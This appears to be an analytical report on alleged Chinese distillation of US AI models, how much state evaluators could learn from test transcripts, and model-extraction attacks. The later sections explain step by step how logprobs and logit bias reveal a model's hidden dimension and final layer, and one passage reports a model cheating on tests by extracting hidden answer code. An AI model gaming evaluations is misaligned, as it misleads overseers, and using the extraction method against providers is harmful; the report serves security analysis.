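| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Collected exchanges and reasoning traces for training |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | "Likely" used the outputs throughout its training pipeline |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Prepared data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
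| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Apparently set up a proxy service to collect other users' exchanges |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | Bought transcripts of other users' exchanges for distillation |

At the rate reported for July, DeepSeek sent more queries every five hours than Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But an exchange doesn't necessarily produce a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help develop its training infrastructure.

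The split between companies is also uncertain. Some accounts that Anthropic assigns to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different developers used the same proxy services. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

### Did the answers go into training?

Anthropic states as a fact that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train its Qwen models, but for Zhipu and MiniMax it writes of what is likely or what the evidence suggests. It may have learned some of this from the work the companies gave to Claude. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs, which showed Anthropic part of SenseTime's training process. Anthropic could have direct evidence of training, but it has published only its description of that evidence.

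Chinese researchers' own papers are easier to check. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and The Straits Times published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described having GPT-4 and GPT-4o write non-Chinese training examples, which the team improved and graded before using them to train smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan describes training a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents.

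These papers show that Chinese developers, including a team at one of the accused companies, have trained models on American models' answers, but not that the exchanges Anthropic counted went into Qwen 3.7 or any other flagship model. The researchers used ordinary methods and published them openly, so the papers are not evidence of fraudulent accounts.

### The agencies' list of models

The US government repeated the accusation in a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the memorandum's author, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios, wrote of proxy accounts and ways around models' safeguards. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed government account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns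 Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies handle signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal law enforcement, respectively.

The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's brand outside China. They say these companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by late 2024. For several companies, they list the American models involved and the skills the developer wanted, such as coding or tool use.

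The entry for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, but Claude 3.7 came out that February. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out in August and late September 2025, after the alleged distillation ended. Two other names on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't the names of OpenAI products, though the agencies may mean versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

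Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of this. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in mid-2025, and some developers claimed that it had drawn on Gemini, as FDD notes. V3 also had several successors under the same name, including V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 that December. V3.2 could have learned from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek couldn't have queried either model as a customer by mid-2025, because neither was on sale yet. So the later versions explain why the two models are on the list, but not the period the agencies give. The simplest explanation is that the campaign lasted longer than the agencies wrote, or that they combined records from different periods.

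The claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, to improve its M2 model, which had come out in October. This could only be true of a later update to M2.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so Moonshot would not have needed a secret account to use it. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data taken from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model. Anthropic's September report doesn't support this. It mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, but discusses Fable only in connection with Zhipu, which tried it and gave up. It says Moonshot's queries went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacked or left out.

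None of this refutes the claim that the six companies sent queries, but it does make the list an unreliable guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one. The agencies are not a fully separate source either. The American companies hold the query logs, and Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so some of the government's evidence may come from those American companies.

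The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, and they infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone can't support that claim, because a developer could send 100 million queries and still owe most of its progress to its own data, methods and computing power. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, so it could only have left out data that DeepSeek had collected by then.

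### Did distillation narrow the gap?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In his April memorandum, Kratsios had made the weaker claim that distillation could let foreign actors release products that seem to perform comparably on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International.

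The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that works on technological competition with China, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* in October 2026. It gives a figure of at least 44.8 million exchanges by four Chinese companies. This figure is the sum of Anthropic's February and June totals, so it is not additional evidence that the queries took place. The separate figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million because the February total was rounded down. SCSP warns that the counts are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

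SCSP also compares the countries' best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP estimated these values from a chart. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP cautions that the scores don't establish why a gap narrows, since they can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

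The timing supports that caution. The American lead narrowed mostly before the periods that the accusers describe in detail, and it grew again during 2025, when the agencies say several of the companies were distilling American models. Distillation may still have had an effect, since Chinese developers may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing, and the American lead might have grown even more in 2025 without it.

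Interconnects, an AI newsletter whose author helped build the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate how useful the February campaigns were. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The newsletter concluded that this was enough to make a meaningful difference to the two companies' fine-tuning, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model.

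The judgement on DeepSeek is reasonable but depends on what the company already had. A thousand well-chosen traces greatly improved Muennighoff and colleagues' student model at contest mathematics, so 150,000 exchanges is not in itself a small number. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and a working reinforcement learning method. The estimate also predates the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July.

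Interconnects gives two other reasons for doubt. Training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, so a developer still has research to do after collecting the answers. The best models now also need reinforcement learning, in which the student has to make its own attempts, though a teacher can grade them.

Anthropic says its own experiments show that distillation can significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, answers on harmless topics would be more useful to a rival than the narrow imitation experiments of 2023 suggest. But Anthropic's report gives no experimental details or scores, so other researchers can't assess how large the effect is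 or which student models it applies to.

Computing power is another possible explanation for Chinese progress. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. If so, some of the improvement that Washington attributes to distillation may have come from better hardware.

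### China's reply and the accusers' interests

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' claims as groundless on 9 September. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to the state-run Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The newspaper added that the agencies had provided no evidence. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

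The ministry counters that American companies use the same technique, which is a weaker claim than saying that a particular American company trained on a Chinese model's answers. American developers could often train on answers from open-weight Chinese models without a special account, and this would be legitimate where the licence allows it.

The ministry defended distillation in general, while the American complaint is mostly about how the Chinese companies got access. Anthropic describes false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen login credentials. Toner points out that using a model's answers to train a competitor breaches the American companies' terms of service, which is a contractual violation. A developer could breach those terms with an honestly opened account, or use a fraudulent account for something other than distillation.

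The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. If Chinese progress depends on American models, that progress is weaker evidence that the controls have failed. On the day of the advisory, Bessent similarly said that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". Companies that sell access to closed models also gain if customers or lawmakers come to distrust cheaper Chinese competitors.

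Not all of these interests favour exaggeration. Osmonbekov (2026) linked the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's stock-market listing and to whether the company can defend its technical lead. A company in that position has little reason to announce that a rival got past its defences and took 151 million exchanges. It has a clearer interest in claiming that these exchanges explain Chinese progress, which is also the claim with the least public evidence.

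### What did the Chinese government know?

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". For a visit by a rival's testers, it matters more whether a state laboratory would pass a model's answers to Chinese developers, and government awareness of what companies do is only indirect evidence of that.

At least some Chinese officials knew of the American complaints by July 2026, when US Commerce Department officials raised them with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the talks. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. One person also told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

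The Chinese government encourages distillation, but Reuters found no instruction to distil American models in the government documents it reviewed. In January 2026, eight agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that includes support for distillation, which makes models cheaper to run in factories.

One of Anthropic's cases suggests that some people working for the state did not know what the companies were doing. A user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded surveillance data about a single person, including video from cameras outside military sites, to what the user thought was Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude, so the data ended up with an American company. The user very likely did not know this, though other parts of the government may have known about the practice.

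The links between the accused companies and the state are better documented. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security. SCSP reports that the state uses DeepSeek and Qwen models but has only indirect ties to MiniMax and Moonshot. US officials have said that DeepSeek willingly supports China's military and intelligence operations. Many organisations buy systems built on open-weight models, and the military's contracts to do so don't show that it supplies the companies with training data.

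Some institutions linked to China's military appear to distil American models themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found several such institutions collecting American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) also describes papers on this work and identifies reasoning traces as the main target. A state tester might therefore have colleagues who could use a model's answers without involving a company.

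None of the public accusations describes a state body giving a company the answers it collected during an evaluation, but Chinese companies would have a reason to want such answers. SenseTime was buying other people's transcripts, according to Anthropic, and the companies put great effort into reaching models that any American customer can use. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. An evaluation account for a model like that would give testers answers that the companies apparently could not get through their proxy services.

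## How much could be distilled within the queries an evaluation needs?

An evaluation works through a fixed list of tasks in days or weeks, so testers would collect far fewer answers than a company running thousands of accounts for months. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a test has 500 tasks, gives the model 10 attempts at each and uses 50,000 tokens per attempt:

500 × 10 = 5,000 transcripts

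5,000 × 50,000 = 250 million tokens

A transcript is the record of one attempt, including the model's text, the commands it ran and the results. The test would produce 5,000 transcripts, five times the number of examples Muennighoff and colleagues used to teach a student model contest mathematics, but less than 1% of the 800,000 samples used to train the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Whether that is a lot depends on what the rival wants its model to learn and how many of the transcripts it can use.

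### How large are real evaluations?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, published detailed figures in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Six models were given 398 tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. The paper also draws on AISI's tests with 71 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text. In April 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, including one with 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

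AISI's longest exercises add only a few transcripts. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model made ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Transcripts per model | Token limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, non-hacking tasks | 398 | 10 | 3,980 | 5 to 30 million |
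| AISI, hacking challenges | 71 | 5 | 355 | 50 million |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 million |
| CAISI, hacking challenges | 285 | Not stated | 285 per round of attempts | 1 million (weighted) |
| Illustration | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 used |

The illustration has somewhat more transcripts than AISI's broad test and 14 times as many as its hacking challenges. Some tests are smaller. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a suite of 69 tasks.

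The illustration's 50,000 tokens per attempt look far too low beside these limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks. It reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Testers therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. If all 355 attempts at AISI's hacking challenges used 50 million tokens each, they would use 17.75 billion in total, or 71 times the illustration's total.

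### Most of those tokens are repeats

An agent works in steps, and at each step the model reads the record so far before it writes the next command. AISI's limits cover input as well as output, so they count that reading every time. If each step adds n tokens to the record and an attempt has k steps, then

tokens counted = n(1 + 2 + … + k) = n·k(k + 1)/2

new text = n·k

An attempt with 100 steps of 1,000 tokens would count as about 5 million tokens but contain only 100,000 tokens of new text. In longer attempts, AISI has the model replace earlier steps with a summary when the record passes 130,000 tokens. With steps of 1,000 tokens, an attempt that used its full budget of 50 million tokens would then contain roughly 760,000 tokens of new text. All 355 attempts together would contain about 270 million, close to the illustration's total. With steps of 5,000 tokens, the total would be about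 1.3 billion. The real totals would be lower because an attempt ends when the model finds the flag.

AISI's costs also suggest that most of the tokens are input. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. CAISI lists a price of $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Even at that price, 50 million output tokens would cost $225.

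The 50,000 tokens in the illustration are therefore more realistic as a count of new text only. Spread over 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, they would count as about 1.3 million tokens, which is in the same range as CAISI's limit.

How the 5,000 transcripts compare with the alleged campaigns also depends on the unit. Anthropic counts exchanges. If an exchange is one request and one reply, a 50-step attempt contains 50 exchanges, and the 5,000 transcripts would contain 250,000. That is more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February but only 0.17% of what it attributed to Alibaba in September.

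### Enough for a narrow skill

A few hundred transcripts can noticeably improve a student model on tasks similar to those it trained on. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a government hacking test. The researchers had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt 658 capture-the-flag challenges from an archive run by Arizona State University. They kept only successful attempts, at most two per challenge, and dropped very long ones. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining 486 transcripts raised its average score on three other hacking benchmarks from 22.0% to 31.9%. DeepSeek-V3, the better of the two teachers, scored 30.3%. The student's score rose almost in proportion to the number of transcripts.

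CAISI takes its 285 challenges from a platform developed by the same university. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, or about 200. If testers repeated the challenges until the model had solved each of those twice, they would have about 400 successful transcripts. That is nearly as many as Zhuo and colleagues used, and these would come from a much stronger teacher model.

Other experiments found large gains from small training sets. In *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026), small agents trained on 404 demonstrations completed 72.4% of tasks they had not seen. With 808 demonstrations they completed 76.9%, compared with the teacher's 88.1%. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 78 transcripts averaging 42,400 tokens, or 3.3 million tokens in all. The model scored 73.5% on a benchmark of agentic work, while GLM-4.5, the best of the comparison models, scored 45.1%.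 This result is weaker evidence because the same research group created the benchmark.

Developers use far more data to train a model for general agentic work. For *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the developers built more than a million task instances, ran an agent on each and kept the valid, complete attempts. A government test would cover only a few hundred tasks, even if it made ten times as many attempts at them.

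A rough formula shows which assumptions matter:

usable transcripts = tasks × share of tasks solved × transcripts kept per task

If the model solves 70% of 500 tasks and the testers keep two transcripts for each solved task, the illustration's 5,000 transcripts shrink to 700, which is still more than Zhuo and colleagues used. If the model solves only 10% of the tasks, 100 transcripts remain, and the main evidence that they would make a useful training set is the result from Xiao and colleagues. Cutting the test to 100 tasks at the 70% success rate leaves 140. The test would need more than 110,000 tasks at that rate to match the 800,000 samples used to train the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, even with ten usable transcripts per solved task.

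The student's existing ability also matters, because a weak student has more to learn from each example. Zhuo and colleagues started with a model that solved 22% of the benchmark tasks. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 32% of its hacking challenges, so a leading Chinese model might still learn from GPT-5.5's solutions. But none of these experiments used a student that strong, and it is unclear how much a few hundred transcripts would help.

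### Answers that customers do not get

Most transcripts in the alleged campaigns came from ordinary work such as coding. Government tests concentrate on hacking, biology and the ability to act without supervision, the areas where a host developer least wants to help a rival. Models often refuse ordinary customers' requests in these areas, so successful transcripts are scarce. A few hundred of them could help a rival more than the same number of extra coding transcripts.

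Evaluators may also get versions of a model that customers never use. OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. A rival's testers with the same access could read the full reasoning behind each successful attack, including attacks that the public version might refuse to attempt.

Testers may see a model before its release, and sometimes several versions of it. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first round of testing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed a simulated network, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. It also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A rival with both sets of transcripts could see what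 the newer version does differently.

### What people can learn from a few transcripts

Three successful attacks on a simulated network are far too few to train a model on, but a hacking expert could still learn from them. The transcripts show which weaknesses the model tried first, which tools it used and how it recovered from mistakes.

A rival could also put a transcript into its own model's prompt. Zhuo and colleagues tested something similar with write-ups, the reports that human players publish after solving a challenge. They removed the flags and gave the models matching write-ups as hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then solved 46.4% of all challenges, up from 36.2%, even though only 23% of them had write-ups. A hint like this helps mainly with the challenge it describes, so a transcript from an artificial network would be less useful against a real one.

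How much people learn also depends on who designed the task. Testers who build a simulated network already know at least one way through it, so the model can only show them another. If they ask the model to find unknown flaws in real software, such as the program that runs the hospital's network in the earlier example, a successful transcript may contain a discovery that nobody on the team could have made. A good answer to an open-ended biology question can also be useful, even if nobody trains a model on it.

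A test result alone can be informative. A competitor that learns a model can complete "Cooling Tower" knows that the task is within reach of current methods and may decide to invest in that ability. But AISI published this result, so nobody needs an account to learn it.

### Why test transcripts make poor training data

The accused companies used thousands of accounts to hide their identities, but a host developer would know who its testers were. It could compare their prompts with the agreed task list, cap the number of queries and hold a named government responsible for violations. Looking for suspicious patterns would help less, because Anthropic identifies distillation partly by large volumes of repetitive prompts in a few areas, and an honest test that repeats hundreds of hacking tasks ten times each looks much the same. The developer also couldn't tell from the testers' identities what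 they do with the transcripts at home.

Repeated attempts at one task add less variety than attempts at different tasks. They can also fill a training set with easy tasks, which is why Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two attempts per challenge. Some repetition can still be useful. *C-World* (2026) describes 1,170 training samples from 50 tasks. On one tool-use benchmark, models trained on these samples beat models with training sets about a hundred times larger.

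Many attempts also fail, and the successes tend to come from easy tasks that a rival's model may already be able to solve. Zhuo and colleagues had this problem with their teacher models, which solved many challenges rarely or never. Stronger models fail less often. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally solve tasks more consistently across attempts. So failures will protect a host developer less as its models improve. Failed attempts also have some value as training data, since the traces used to train Muennighoff and colleagues' student model included many wrong answers.

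A rival that trained its own model on every attempt marked as a success could teach it to cheat, because some apparent successes come from cheating. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

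Evaluators choose tasks to measure ability, so they include easy ones, very hard ones and ones that a program can grade. Someone assembling training data would choose differently. For example, Xiao and colleagues took 60 of their 78 training tasks from the real work of developers and researchers and selected the other 18 from several thousand candidates. Testers could add prompts chosen for training to an evaluation, but the host developer would see them.

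If the rival trained a model on transcripts from its own hacking tasks, it would also lose those tasks as a test of how well that model handles new ones. Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges from their training tasks because those challenges also appeared in the benchmarks they used for testing.

### Can't a rival just buy the answers?

A rival could object that it doesn't need a government evaluation to collect 5,000 transcripts. They would cost about $50,000 at AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, and less than $300,000 even at AISI's maximum. Newer models may cost more, but a government could easily pay several times as much. Proxy services in China already resell Claude.

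For some skills, a rival doesn't need a closed model. Zhuo and colleagues used only open-weight teachers. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes how to create hacking transcripts without running challenges. One model plays the hacker and another plays the computer, using a public write-up to produce realistic responses and give hints when the hacker gets stuck. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, training on 9,464 of these transcripts brought the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 33.4%, slightly higher than training on their own 486 transcripts did. This method depends on published solutions, so it can't supply attacks that only the strongest closed models have worked out.

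The objection is convincing if the tested model is already on sale and the testers get the same version as paying customers, with the safeguards on and no extra access to its reasoning. A few thousand more transcripts would then add almost nothing to what a rival can buy, or to the millions of exchanges that Chinese developers have allegedly already collected.

If the developer doesn't sell the model to the public, even a small test would give a rival something new. For example, Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic has said Mythos is too powerful for general release.

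If a model is about to go on sale, the advantage of test access is temporary. If the release comes a month after the test, the rival gets the answers a month earlier than it could have bought them, and it may need much of that month to prepare the data and train on it. Test access to a version without safeguards stays valuable for longer because customers will still get refusals after the release, unless they find a way around them. Customers also will not see the raw reasoning if the developer continues to hide it.

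## Can queries recover a model's architecture or weights?

Besides saving a model's answers, testers could try to calculate some of its weights from its outputs. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues published *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. An API is the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to a model.

For a very simple model, the calculation is school algebra. Suppose a bank's model takes d facts about a loan applicant, x₁ to x_d, and returns the probability p that the applicant will repay. If the model is a logistic regression, then

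ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each query gives one equation for the unknown weights w₁ to w_d and the constant b. A model that uses 20 facts has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries recover the whole model.

Later work distinguished two goals in copying a model, accuracy and fidelity. A copy is accurate if it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, even if it makes different mistakes. It has fidelity if it gives the same output as the original for every input. Distillation aims at accuracy, while recovering all the weights would give fidelity.

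From 2019 onwards, researchers made copies that matched the outputs of small neural networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The output of such a network changes along straight lines, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. An attacker can find these bends by changing the input in tiny steps. The change in slope at a bend reveals the weights of the unit that switched, except for their overall scale.

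*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains why these methods fail on commercial language models. The models take discrete tokens as input, so testers cannot change the input by tiny amounts. They also use activation functions other than ReLU and contain components, such as attention, that the methods cannot handle. They are far larger than any network extracted this way, and the services that host them round the numbers they return. Before that paper, some researchers had recovered a language model's final layer, but only when the rest of the model was already public, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models.

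### The last layer

Carlini and colleagues went after the last layer of models whose other layers were secret too. This layer turns the hidden vector h, the list of numbers that the rest of the model has computed from the prompt, into the logits z:

z = Wh

W is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in h. It has many more rows than columns. In LLaMA 65B, an open model Meta released in 2023, W has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns.

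A toy model with a five-token vocabulary and a hidden dimension of two shows how a model's outputs reveal its width. The table gives the toy model's W and its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| "no" | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| "unsure" | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| "maybe" | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
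| "never" | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

An attacker who can read logits sees only the five numbers under each prompt. In every row, the logit for C equals twice the logit for A plus the logit for B. A fourth prompt's logits would also be a mixture of those for A and B, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker concludes that the hidden dimension is two. If it were three, the logits for C would normally not be a mixture of those for A and B.

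With a real model, the attacker sends thousands of prompts and counts how many of the resulting lists of logits are independent. Rounding adds a small error to every number, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of the collection, which measure how far the lists extend in each independent direction. The toy model would have two large singular values and a third close to zero that comes only from rounding. The values drop sharply at one point when sorted from largest to smallest, and the number of values before the drop is the hidden dimension.

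Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose dimensions they could check. Their estimate was within one of the true figure for five of them, including 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768 because, they found, the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation yields the weights in W, up to an unknown linear transformation. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave every logit unchanged, so an attacker who sees only logits couldn't tell the two versions apart. In general, the attacker obtains WG, where G is an unknown square matrix whose width is the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues had the true weights, so they could correct for G, and the remaining error was tiny.

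### Reading logits that a service hides

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. Several did return logprobs for the most likely tokens and let customers set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to the logit of a chosen token. Customers used the bias to block unwanted words, for example, but an attacker could use it to push other tokens into the returned list and see their logprobs.

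Take the earlier three-token vocabulary, in which "yes", "no" and "unsure" have logits of 4, 2 and 1, and suppose the service shows only the top two. An attacker adds a bias of 10 to "unsure", which raises its logit to 11. The service now shows logprobs of about −0.001 for "unsure" and −7.001 for "yes". The difference is 7, and subtracting the bias of 10 leaves −3, the true gap between the two logits. For any hidden token i, a top token r, their displayed logprobs y and a bias B, the rule is

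zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

OpenAI's service showed five logprobs at a time, so each query could reveal four hidden logits relative to the top one. The attacker repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, or for slightly more tokens than the hidden dimension if the goal is only to find that dimension.

Tighter limits slowed the attack but did not stop it. If a service shows only the top token's logprob, the attacker can lower the logit of a hidden token and see how much the top token's probability rises. Even without logprobs, the attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it. The bias required is the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. The most efficient attack without logprobs took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the attack with five logprobs.

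Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the dimensions they found.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
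| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the final layers of the last three models. They also withheld the two gpt-3.5-turbo dimensions at OpenAI's request.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected almost 6,000 complete outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. That guess is weaker evidence than the figures OpenAI confirmed.

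### Why the attack stops at one layer

The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, 0.4% of the total. Queries recover even those weights only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix G, which has 67 million entries.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so linear algebra can undo it. The deeper layers also apply nonlinear functions, and different weights can produce the same result.

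Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that much of what lies below the last layer cannot be recovered from outputs by any method. In a toy network, 87.5% of the degrees of freedom in one weight matrix had no effect on any output, because the inputs never used the corresponding directions. Khilar could also add two units that cancelled each other out without changing anything an attacker could see. A real model's inputs probably use many more directions, so the 87.5% figure doesn't apply there. A thief also wouldn't need weights that never affect the output, since a copy would work just as well with different ones. The result rules out recovering such weights exactly but leaves open whether someone could find an equivalent set.

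### What services return in 2026

OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them, making the attack harder or more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped returning logprobs for the tokens in a customer's prompt. Those logprobs had made extraction cheaper. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that major models no longer accept the kind of query the 2024 attack relied on.

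Recent papers differ on what customers still receive. According to *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026), providers typically return text without any probabilities. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial services return one logprob for each generated token and no longer allow logit bias. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the top 20 logits as something a standard service exposes. The papers may be describing different services, or different models on the same service. None of the three descriptions includes the combination of logprobs and logit bias that made the 2024 attack cheap.

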